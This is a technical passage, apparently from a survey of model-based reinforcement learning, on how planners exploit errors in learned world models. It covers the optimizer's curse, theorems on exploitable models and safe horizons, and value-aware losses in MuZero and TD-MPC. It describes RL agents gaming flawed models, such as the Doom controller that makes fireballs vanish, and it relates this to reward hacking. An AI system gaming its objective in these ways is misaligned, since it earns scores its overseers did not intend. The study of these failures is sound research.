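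This favourable picture depends on every plan having errors of the same size. Suppose instead that 100 familiar plans are worth 1 each, and the model estimates their values with errors of standard deviation 0.1, while some unfamiliar plans are worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among the familiar plans will be about 1.25. The estimate for a single unfamiliar plan exceeds that about one time in ten. With ten unfamiliar plans, at least one does so about two times in three, and with 100, practically always. Each unfamiliar plan added to the search therefore lowers the expected true value of the chosen plan. Distribution shift causes the large errors, and choosing the highest estimate selects plans whose values the model has overestimated.

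An accurate prediction can even put a plan at a disadvantage. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers an auction where ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one bidder knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A plan that the model predicts perfectly is just as unlikely to be chosen over nine equally good plans that the model predicts badly.

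The standard statistical correction is to pull each estimate towards the average. Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers the estimated value of the top-ranked option to a realistic level but doesn't change which option is chosen. The choice can change only if the planner corrects unreliable estimates more than reliable ones.

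### Correlated errors and deeper search

Plans in a search tree share their early steps, so the errors in their predictions are correlated. Any error common to every plan shifts all the predictions equally and doesn't change which plan scores highest. Arbuzov makes this point about leaderboards where the same judges score every entry. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected overestimate falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$. For 1,000 plans and a correlation of 0.9, that is about $1.02\sigma$ instead of $3.24\sigma$.

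Deeper search, by contrast, can increase the overestimate. With two actions per step, there are 1,024 action sequences of length 10 and about a million of length 20. For normal errors, correlated or not, the expected overestimate among $N$ equally good plans is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so having a thousand times as many plans raises this bound only from $3.7\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$. But longer plans also have larger errors. If every step adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the total error of an $H$-step plan has standard deviation $\sigma_1\sqrt{H}$. The bound is then about $1.18\,\sigma_1 H$, so it doubles when the depth doubles.

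### Why overestimates do more harm to the choice

The $2\epsilon$ bound on planning loss allowed equally for undervaluing the best policy and overvaluing the chosen one, but overvaluation is more likely to matter. Any policy in the search can become the chosen one if its value is overestimated by enough, while undervaluation matters only for the best policy.

Suppose 99 plans are worth 1 and one is worth 0. If the model undervalues 98 of the good plans, the planner can still pick the remaining good one and get 1. If the model overvalues only the bad plan, by more than 1, the planner picks that plan and gets 0.

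Underestimates can matter more when the agent can collect new data. An agent that acts on an overestimate finds out that the prediction was wrong, but an underestimate may last indefinitely because it keeps the agent from trying the plan.

### When a model must reverse some preference

The selection argument treats errors as random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks instead what must be true of any imperfect model. It defines a model as exploitable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a task, if $\Pi$ contains two policies that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders:

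$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Only the order counts. A model that halves the value of every policy is badly wrong about values, but it is not exploitable.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states (all reachable), at least two actions, and a discount factor below 1. The set $\Pi$ must also contain an open subset, which means it includes at least one policy that gives every action some probability, along with all policies whose probabilities are slightly different. Under these conditions the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or unless the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

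The proof considers small changes to a policy. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which the true value rises fastest, and the gradient of $\hat J$ is the same for the predicted value. If they point in different directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the gradients to point the same way throughout the open subset. Because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends to the whole policy space, so the model and the environment rank all policies identically.

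Restricting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the optimum. It covers the set of nearly deterministic policies too.

Value equivalence is rigid in the same way. If a model gives exactly the right value for every policy in an open region around the current one, it gives the right value for all policies. This doesn't apply to the swapped model, which is reliable only when the probability of $d$ in $y$ is exactly zero. Even a small probability of $d$ usually introduces a correspondingly small error.

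### The difference from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the transitions are correct and the reward function is wrong. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that two reward functions also rank some pair of policies in opposite orders on any policy set with an open subset, again apart from the trivial and equivalent cases. The new theorem includes theirs as a special case, but it needed a different proof because a policy's value is linear in the rewards and not in the transition probabilities.

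Results for rewards and transition models differ when there are only finitely many policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an imperfect substitute that reverses no preference between policies, under a mild condition that the 2026 paper corrects. Such a substitute can treat some policies as tied, for example. The 2026 paper proves that this guarantee doesn't extend to transition models by giving a task and three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model, so no model can produce a different but harmless ranking.

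The paper introduces this result with the claim that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but its counterexample does not support that claim. If every model ranks the three policies correctly, no model is exploitable. The counterexample rules out a general theorem that exploitable models exist for finite policy sets. Whether a particular model is exploitable on a finite set, such as the deterministic policies, depends on the task.

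### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi) > \varepsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities shows that the model's errors on the two policies must total more than $2\varepsilon$. If Lobel and Parr's bound limits each error to $\varepsilon$, this is impossible. Solving for the horizon at which their bound equals $\varepsilon$ gives the safe horizon:

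$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest total-variation distance between the model's transitions and the real ones for any state and action. If $1/(1-\gamma) \le H(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies. A simpler sufficient condition is $1/(1-\gamma) < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

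With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To keep the same tolerance over 100 steps, the model could misplace only about 0.0001 of the probability per step. Because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions, a single action missing from the log can ruin the guarantee, since the data alone cannot establish that $\delta$ is small for that action.

### How much the theorems say about losses

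Whether a model is exploitable does not determine how much a planner loses by using it. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 5 in the environment, and a model values them at 10, 7 and 5. Taking the first action 30% of the time and the third 70% of the time is worth 6.5 in both the environment and the model. The environment ranks this mixture above the second action and the model ranks it below, so the model is exploitable. But a planner using the model still picks the first action, which is the best one.

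The paper compares its bounds with the actual reversals in four pairs of transition models, at $\gamma = 0.9$. Its policies differ only in the probability of one action, and each policy uses the same probability in all three states.

| Relationship between the two models | Transition distance $\delta$ | Largest reversal | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives all policies the same value | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
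| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The pair with the largest transition distance has a much smaller reversal than the pair at 0.64, so $\delta$ predicts the damage poorly. The bound is tight only in that some environment reaches it.

The first row shows that a model can be unexploitable under this definition and still lead to poor planning. A model that gives every policy the same value can never reverse a preference, but a planner using it has no basis for choosing and might return the worst policy. The safe horizon does limit the planner's loss to at most $2\varepsilon$, because its proof bounds the error on every policy by $\varepsilon$.

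### Early demonstrations

The best-known early case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a task from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then optimized a small controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller found tricks that don't work in the real game. Some ways of moving kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some episodes, and certain movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form.

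The model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each controller in the real game, where a random policy scored 210.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
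| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Selection explains little of the failure in the top row. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters did not shoot, no matter what the controller did. Nearly every policy got a perfect score, so the scores were no use for training, and the trained controller did no better than random play. This model is close to the one that gives all policies the same value. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of selection, since the controller had to find the particular movements that triggered the error. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such tricks less reliable, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the game than in the model.

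*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the Doom experiment in a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, and concludes that constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. The experiment does not test that claim, because it varied the model's randomness, not the optimizer's strength.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compared two optimizers planning with the same models of the half-cheetah robot, trained for 300 episodes. A sampling method similar to TD-MPC2's scored 10,955 on average. Adam, which follows the model's gradients toward higher predicted reward, failed completely and drove the simulated robot into unstable states. Adam scored 12,796 once a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories kept it near the training data. On cart-pole, which has one control dimension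 instead of six, neither optimizer exploited the model noticeably.

Optimizing by sampling can also exploit a model's errors. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019) used sampling to optimize action sequences for the half-cheetah robot after only five episodes of training. The resulting plans had high predicted rewards that the robot did not earn when it carried them out.

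The problem occurred even with a large dataset in a simulated chemical reactor that Boney, Di Palo and colleagues controlled through three valves. They trained the model on about half a million steps and used Adam to plan a rapid increase in production. The plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor departed from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. All the training data came from a conventional control system with randomly chosen targets, so they probably included few valve movements like the ones in the plan.

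## Weaknesses in the losses used to train decision-aware models

A planner exploits a model's errors, and some of those errors come from the training loss. Even with unlimited data, the usual decision-aware losses can score a wrong model better than the true one, partly because value equivalence compares average values, while the losses used in practice compare individual random samples.

### One family of losses

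Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, combine Farahmand's iterative loss and MuZero's loss into one family with two settings, $m$ and $b$. As in MuZero's training, the model runs along recorded actions. After $m$ steps the environment had reached state $s_m$, and the model predicts $\hat s_m$. The loss is

$$L_{m,b} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(V(\hat s_m) - \big(r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b-1} + \gamma^b V_{\text{tar}}(s_{m+b})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

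$m$ is the number of steps the model runs, and $b$ is the number of real rewards in the target before a value estimate, $V_{\text{tar}}$, replaces the rest.

With $b=0$, the target is the value estimate at $s_m$, and the loss is the single-sample form of Farahmand's loss, which trains only the model. With $b \ge 1$, it becomes MuZero's loss, which trains the model and the value function together. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, uses $b=1$. With $m=0$, the loss no longer involves the model and becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning, which fits a value function to real experience.

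A loss is calibrated if minimizing it always gives a correct solution when one is available. A model is correct here if the average next-state value it predicts is right.

### The variance penalty

The one-step value-aware loss compares two averages, but in practice training has one recorded next state $s'$ and often draws just one next state $\hat s$ from the model. To see what difference this makes, write each value as its mean plus a deviation and square the difference. The cross terms average to zero because the two draws are independent, which leaves

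$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s)-V(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat s)-\mathbb{E}V(s')\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}V(\hat s) + \operatorname{Var}V(s').$$

The first term is the intended loss. The last term depends only on the environment, so it doesn't affect which model minimizes the loss. The middle term penalizes any model whose predictions vary, including the true model.

For the robot's jump, the far side is worth 10 and the ditch 0. Suppose the model gives the jump a probability $q$ of success. The squared error is 100 when the model's draw and the real one disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expected loss is $100\,(0.3q + 0.7(1-q)) = 70 - 40q$. The true model, with $q=0.7$, has a loss of 42. Candidate B, with $q=0.9$, has a loss of 34, and a model in which the jump never fails has the lowest possible loss, 30. A planner using this last model values the jump at 9, chooses it over the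 bridge, and earns 6.3 on average instead of the bridge's 7. More data would not change the ranking of these models, because the losses are already expected values.

Averaging the values of $k$ model draws divides the penalty by $k$. The best-scoring $q$ is 0.9 with two draws, 0.77 with four and 0.72 with ten. In this example, four draws are barely enough for the planner to choose the bridge.

The penalty can also be removed completely. If the draws have values $v_1,\dots,v_k$ with mean $\bar v$, training subtracts

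$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i-\bar v)^2,$$

which on average equals the penalty. The minimum then moves to $q=0.7$. This takes at least two draws, since a single draw has no spread, but the model can supply as many as needed from the same state. (The formula in the main text of the calibration paper is exact only for two draws and subtracts too much for more. The proof uses the right amount.)

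### A further problem with learning values

This correction does not remove another fault in MuZero's loss. The loss trains the value function at the state the model predicted, using the rewards that followed the state the robot reached. When transitions are random, the two states can differ even if the model is perfect.

Suppose the robot's model has the right odds for the jump, and the value function trains only on predicted states. Whether the model predicts the far side or the ditch, the real robot landed in the ditch three times in ten, so jumps train the values of both states towards 7. If the log has as many bridge crossings as jumps, the crossings raise the far side's value to about 8.8. The planner then values the bridge at 5.9 and the jump at 7.4, so it chooses the jump.

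Correcting the variance makes the average value across predicted states right, but individual states can still have the wrong values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary temporal-difference loss. Their results for each combination follow.

| Model | Environment | Iterative loss ($m\ge1$, $b=0$) | MuZero loss ($m\ge1$, $b\ge1$) | Temporal-difference ($m=0$, $b\ge1$) |
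|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | calibrated | calibrated | calibrated |
| Stochastic | Deterministic | uncalibrated, correctable | uncalibrated for values | calibrated |
| Deterministic | Stochastic | calibrated | calibrated | calibrated |
| Stochastic | Stochastic | uncalibrated, correctable | uncalibrated for values | calibrated |

The second row needs a qualification for deterministic environments, where the true model has no variance and so incurs no penalty. Even there, the penalty can distort training if the learned model always keeps some randomness, or while it is still learning to be deterministic.

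### Experiments with the corrected losses

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues first tested the losses on 1,000 randomly generated problems of a type called Garnet, each with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. The models had limited capacity, the policy was fixed, and the experimenters supplied the true rewards. When transitions were random, the corrected iterative loss reliably gave the smallest error in the value function, ahead of the uncorrected losses and a KL-based baseline. When transitions were almost deterministic, the correction made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even then, because the models began training with nearly uniform predictions. Because the policy was fixed, these experiments tested value estimation and not planning, but a further test with policy improvement on a 5×5 grid gave mostly the same results.

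They then trained TD-MPC-style agents on seven simulated tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog, using 20 or 30 runs per task (the text and captions differ). Each agent had either a deterministic or a stochastic latent model, and the correction used four draws. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks, helped the iterative loss less, and made little difference on the dog tasks. It also made the models trained with the iterative loss more random without noticeably changing their value error, so the researchers conjecture that correcting value learning matters more than correcting the model.

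Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit, as it did in the Doom experiment. But on the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with the iterative loss did best.

An earlier experiment in *λ-models* added noise to the actions of a running humanoid. A little noise did not hurt performance. At the highest noise level, the agent trained with MuZero's loss did no better than one trained without a value-aware loss, while the performance of the agent trained with the iterative loss declined less.

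### When one predicted state can stand in for many

According to the table, a deterministic model can be good enough for a stochastic environment, but it has to predict a single next state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. The calibration paper proves that such a model exists if the state space is compact and connected and the transitions and value function are continuous. For example, if the value rises smoothly from 0 at the ditch to 10 at the far side, some point in between has value 7, even if the robot can't land there. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right prediction.

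This seems to conflict with a counterexample from Jiang, in which a wrong deterministic model achieves a lower loss than the true model. Both actions in the first state lead to state $A$ or state $C$ with equal probability. In $A$, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In $C$, the rewards are reversed. The false model has the same rewards but always predicts a third state, $B$, where either action gives 1/2.

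The data come from a policy that chooses left or right at random. Jiang uses a simplified MuZero loss, which replays the recorded actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. With the true model, the predicted and recorded rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they differ half the time and the loss is 1/2. The false model always predicts 1/2, so it is always off by 1/2 and its loss is (1/2)² = 1/4. The variance penalty accounts for the whole difference. Removing it gives both models a loss of 1/4, so the loss still does not favor the true model.

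| Policy for the second action | True value | Value in the false model |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left in $A$, right in $C$ | 1 | 1/2 |

The false model is right about the random policy that collected the data and every other policy that ignores the state, but wrong about the policy that reacts to the state. If the agent could instead take a sure reward of 0.75 at the start, the planner would take it and earn 0.25 less than it could have.

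The two results are consistent because the proof concerns a single value function, and none of the three states is the right prediction for every policy. Under the random policy, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all worth 1/2, so $B$ has the right average value. Under the policy that reacts to the state, $A$ and $C$ are worth 1 while $B$ is still worth 1/2, so predicting $A$ would be right and predicting $B$ is wrong. But predicting $A$ would be wrong for "always left", which earns 1 in $A$ and only 1/2 on average.

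The existing log can be used to detect the false model, as with the swapped model, through either maximum likelihood or a new value target. With the reacting policy's values as the target, the false model's one-step squared error is 1/4, while the true model's is zero. State $B$ never appears in the log, but Jiang notes that the problem remains if the environment sometimes goes there.

### An error on one action sequence in a million

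In Jiang's other counterexample, the environment and the model are both deterministic. An episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the agent goes left or right. Only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The state doesn't depend on earlier actions, so there is effectively one state per step.

The false model keeps the whole history of actions as its state. Its rewards are the same, except that going right at every step gives a reward of 100 instead of 0.

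A random policy collects the data, taking each action half the time. Another policy can at most double that frequency, so no state-action pair is more than twice as common under the new policy as in the data. By the usual measure this is excellent coverage. However, the reward-prediction loss can separate the two models only if an episode goes right at every step, which has probability $(1/2)^H$. For $H=20$ that is about one in a million, and a log of 10,000 episodes has less than a 1% chance of including such an episode. A planner that searches the false model thoroughly will choose this sequence, which has a predicted return of 100 and an actual return of 0, when a return of 1 was available.

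Adding MuZero's value predictions would hardly help while the values are the random policy's. MuZero's training covers five steps. After five steps to the right, the random policy has a $1/2^{15}$ chance of completing the sequence, so the false model overestimates the policy's value by only 0.003.

Maximum likelihood rules out the false model almost immediately, because after the first move to the right the model predicts a state with "right" in its history, which differs from the real next state. The logged next states contain the necessary information, but the reward-prediction loss does not use them. With that loss, the data would have to cover whole action sequences, and the amount needed grows exponentially with $H$.

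Most of the false model's states never occur in the log, so one might object that the log doesn't really cover this problem. Jiang accepts that this is reasonable, and notes that a coverage condition based on the model's own occupancy would exclude the example. But maximum likelihood succeeds without that stronger condition. The example also works with a latent model, where every real state appears in the log and the false history exists only in the model's internal state.

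These are worst cases, and the loss can work in more structured settings. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) gives proofs for MuZero-style learning of a latent model in a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

### Values at states the agent has never seen

Jiang's simplified loss ignores what the predicted states are. The one-step value-aware loss depends on them only through the value function, which may never have been trained on them. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) identified this as a reason why value-aware losses had performed poorly with neural networks. Suppose the true next state has a value of 10, and the model predicts an impossible robot position that the value network also happens to value at 10. The loss then treats the prediction as correct. The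 next update of the value network may change that position's value completely, and gradient descent may be unable to move the prediction back to a realistic position.

They observed this in a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright. They trained a series of value functions separately, then fitted models to each one in turn, using states sampled evenly from the whole state space. A linear model stayed stable under the value-aware loss. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units fitted the first value function well, but diverged when the value function changed. It had come to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach. The dataset had no gaps that could explain this, so the loss was at fault.

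Their alternative, VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. It uses the slope of the value function at the observed next state $s'$ to estimate how much each prediction error matters. Let $e_i$ be the error in dimension $i$ of the state and $g_i$ the slope of $V$ in that dimension. For small errors,

$$\big(V(\hat s)-V(s')\big)^2 \approx \Big(\sum_i g_i e_i\Big)^2.$$

This expression still allows large errors to cancel. With slopes of 3 and 1, errors of 1 and $-3$ give a loss of zero, and so do errors a thousand times larger, for which the approximation is no longer valid. VaGraM therefore minimizes an upper bound, which for $n$ dimensions is

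$$n\sum_i g_i^2 e_i^2.$$

The same two errors now give a loss of 36. This loss is an ordinary squared error with a weight on each dimension. A dimension that doesn't affect the value, such as the brightness of the robot's screen, gets a weight near zero.

Voelcker and colleagues tested this loss, VaGraM, in MBPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With full-sized networks (four layers of 200 units), VaGraM did as well as maximum likelihood. With the smallest networks, it kept almost all of its performance, while the agent trained by maximum likelihood could not keep the robot upright even briefly. VaGraM also did much better when the state included 15 irrelevant dimensions, but with 20, neither method could reliably stabilize the robot. Part of the gap on small networks came from the baseline's use of probabilistic models, since deterministic models trained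 on squared error did better, though still worse than VaGraM.

VaGraM's advantage does not extend to standard benchmarks with full-sized networks. After its developers corrected a bug in their published experiments, VaGraM matched MBPO on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, but was unstable on the four-legged Ant, where the slopes of the value function varied sharply between data points. Normalization fixed the instability on Ant but worsened performance on the other two robots. VaGraM also assumes nearly deterministic transitions, and it relies on the current value function, which goes out of date as the policy improves.

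Results like these gave value-aware losses a poor reputation for a time. Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, found that maximum likelihood often performed better in continuous control and required less computation. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the problem to outdated value estimates and reported good results after addressing it. *λ-models* points to the choice of architecture as another cause. The models in earlier tests of the iterative loss predicted raw states, and the loss worked much better with a latent model and an auxiliary loss.

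### Auxiliary losses

The usual auxiliary loss is latent consistency. With $\phi$ for the encoder and $f$ for the dynamics network, it compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the observation that actually followed:

$$\big\lVert f^m(\phi(s)) - \mathrm{sg}[\phi(s_m)] \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $f^m$ means $m$ steps of the model along the recorded actions, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that the target is treated as fixed during training. Otherwise training could lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, for instance by giving every observation the same encoding. According to *Valdi* (2026), TD-MPC trains on this loss together with reward prediction and temporal-difference learning.

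Latent consistency addresses both of the problems above. It keeps predictions close to the encodings of real observations, on which the value function was trained, and it gives the model a training signal before the value estimates are accurate. It can also distinguish states that have the same value. For example, states $x$ and $y$ of the swapped model give different rewards for action $d$. An encoder that supports correct reward predictions must encode them differently, so the consistency loss penalizes the swap.

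In the calibration paper's humanoid experiments, agents failed completely without the auxiliary loss. They also failed with the auxiliary loss alone, so the value-aware term was also necessary. *λ-models* compared three robots and found that the value-aware term gave a decisive advantage over consistency alone only on the humanoid, the hardest to model. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss also helped on the easier robots.

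Minimizing the consistency loss can conflict with predicting accurate values when the environment is random. A deterministic model minimizes this loss by predicting the average encoding, whose value generally differs from the average value of the possible next states. Suppose the encoder represents the far side as 1 and the ditch as 0, and the average encoding after a jump is 0.7. If the value function is $10z$, the predicted value is 7, which is correct. If it is $10z^2$, which fits the two real states equally well, the predicted value is 4.9. The planner would then value the jump at 4.4 instead of 6.3.

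MuZero-style agents also address untrained values more directly, by training the value and reward networks on the model's own predicted states. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) explain in *EfficientTDMPC* that these networks then learn to compensate for the model's errors. With a deterministic model, as in TD-MPC, training this way avoids the bias that arises when the predicted and real states are separate random draws. But both this training and the consistency loss follow recorded action sequences. When a planner tries a different sequence, the model may again predict states on which the value network has never trained.

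## Measurements of decision-aware models away from their training policy

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model stays accurate when the policy changes. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training so they could test a model on earlier and later policies of the same agent.

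Their error measure takes a real state and a sequence of actions. It adds up the discounted rewards that the model predicts and compares the total with the total that the environment gives for the same actions. For a whole policy, it averages the difference over the sequences that the policy would choose in the environment, then takes the absolute value. The measure doesn't use the value network, so any error comes from the encoder, the dynamics network or the reward prediction.

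### Accuracy across policies

The error on the agent's own policy was close to zero for short horizons and grew with every added step, up to the length of the training sequences (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated its data.

He and colleagues then scored all 256 possible action sequences from each state, using sequences of eight steps in Cart Pole and four steps in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, less likely sequences had larger errors. The trend became clearer later in training, possibly because the agent's behaviour had become more deterministic.

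Many of those sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose, so errors on them might do little harm. The next test therefore used policies the agents had learned, with the model from one training step evaluating the policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own training step. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies, which a planner would need to find. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because policies rarely earn different rewards within five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

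The test probably understates the problem, because its starting states always came from the same period of training as the model, while a later policy would also visit states that the early agent seldom reached. Models were also less accurate on earlier policies, even though the agent had once trained on those policies' games. This may be because the agent kept only its latest 500 games in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

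These experiments cannot show whether the data or the loss caused the errors. An unlikely action sequence is rare in the data, so it also contributes little to the loss. He and colleagues did not train a second model by maximum likelihood on the same games, which would have helped separate the two causes. Their measure also ignores the sign of the error, so it does not show whether the models overvalued or undervalued unfamiliar behaviour.

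### Search with and without the policy's guidance

MuZero's search uses a policy prior, the probabilities that the policy head assigns to actions. Throughout training, MuZero earned clearly more reward by searching than by acting directly on the prior. But this improvement could have come from the value network, which scores the leaves of the search tree.

He and colleagues isolated the model by replacing those scores with random rollouts, which start at a leaf of the search, take random actions in the model and add up the predicted rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with both the learned model and the true one, using either the policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

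| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, far below the true model | better than the prior alone, but limited |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the prior alone, but limited |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the prior alone |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the policy prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, which suggests that the model's errors were responsible. In Breakout, it hurt performance no more with the learned model than with the true one. The failure there may be due as much to weak search as to model errors, since 32 steps of random play give little information about a position even in the real game.

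The rollouts also make the test harder than MuZero's normal planning. They run the model far beyond the five or ten steps used in training and take random actions, whose outcomes the model often predicts badly. The experiment is good evidence that the model cannot support planning from scratch, but weaker evidence about the complete agent, which relies on its value network instead of long rollouts.

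### The policy prior as a restraint

At each node $z$ of the tree, MuZero's search follows the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $\pi$ the policy prior and $N$ the number of visits so far. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits. The search rescales the values in the tree to lie between 0 and 1.

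Suppose a node has had 49 visits and one of its four actions is still untried. Under a uniform prior, the second term for that action is about 2.2, which is larger than the whole range of values, so the search would certainly try it. If the policy prior gives the action a probability of 1%, the term is 0.09, and the search will usually stay with actions it has already tried.

Because the policy head learns to match the visit counts of past searches, it favours the actions the agent has been taking, on which the model is most accurate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the search used the policy head's output as its prior instead of a uniform prior, it stayed closer to the actions the policy head favours, and its simulated trajectories had smaller value errors. MuZero therefore plans conservatively even though nothing in its objective penalizes uncertainty.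 But the prior does not measure uncertainty, so it discourages a rarely chosen action even when the model's predictions for it are accurate.

The restraint also weakens as the search grows, so a large enough search will explore unfamiliar actions however low their prior probability. After 10,000 visits to the node, the term for the same 1% action would be about 1.7.

### How much search adds to a trained agent

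*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero gains from search on eight tasks, including Atari games, the puzzle game Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the full agent 100. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training, and never searched to choose its actions, had a median score of 47. Searching throughout training, both to improve the policy and to choose actions, raised the median to 90, even without search at evaluation.

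In a separate comparison that left out Go, searching at evaluation added 7.4 points. Using 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With more simulations, scores rose slightly in Sokoban and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but fell in a simplified Pac-Man game.

Model error explains only part of this. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, larger searches still added only about 2 points. Search can improve little on a policy that is already good. The main exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

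Performance collapsed under breadth-first search, which expands all actions equally and ignores the policy prior. It collapsed even with the true simulator, when the value network was the only learned component. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and picking the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors after unlikely actions. He and colleagues removed the value network and found the learned model unreliable without the prior to guide the search. Together, the experiments suggest that the value network and the learned model are both accurate mainly near the agent's own behaviour, so a better dynamics model alone would not make unrestricted search reliable.

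### Drifting latent states

MuZero's latent states can depart from the encodings of real observations without harming its predictions. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues showed this on the MountainCar task in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). They traced the same run twice, once by encoding every observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the later latent states with the dynamics network. The two paths lay in different regions of the latent space.

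The loss allows this because it never compares the two paths, and the value head trains on both predicted and encoded states. De Vries and colleagues tested the practical effect by letting agents see the real state only once every several steps. All the agents still solved the task when they saw it every ten steps, although the model was run for only three steps at a time in training. Performance declined with longer gaps, except for one agent trained with a latent consistency loss, which managed gaps of 200 steps. The experiment used one run per setting. The agents acted as they had learned to, so the results are evidence about long predictions but not about unfamiliar policies.

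In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied why search works even though the model's predictions drift from the true states. They trained a decoder to turn latent states back into images in two board games and three Atari games. The images decoded from predicted states got worse with each step, more so in Atari than in the board games. In the board game Gomoku, the search tree included moves onto occupied points and moves after the game had ended, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

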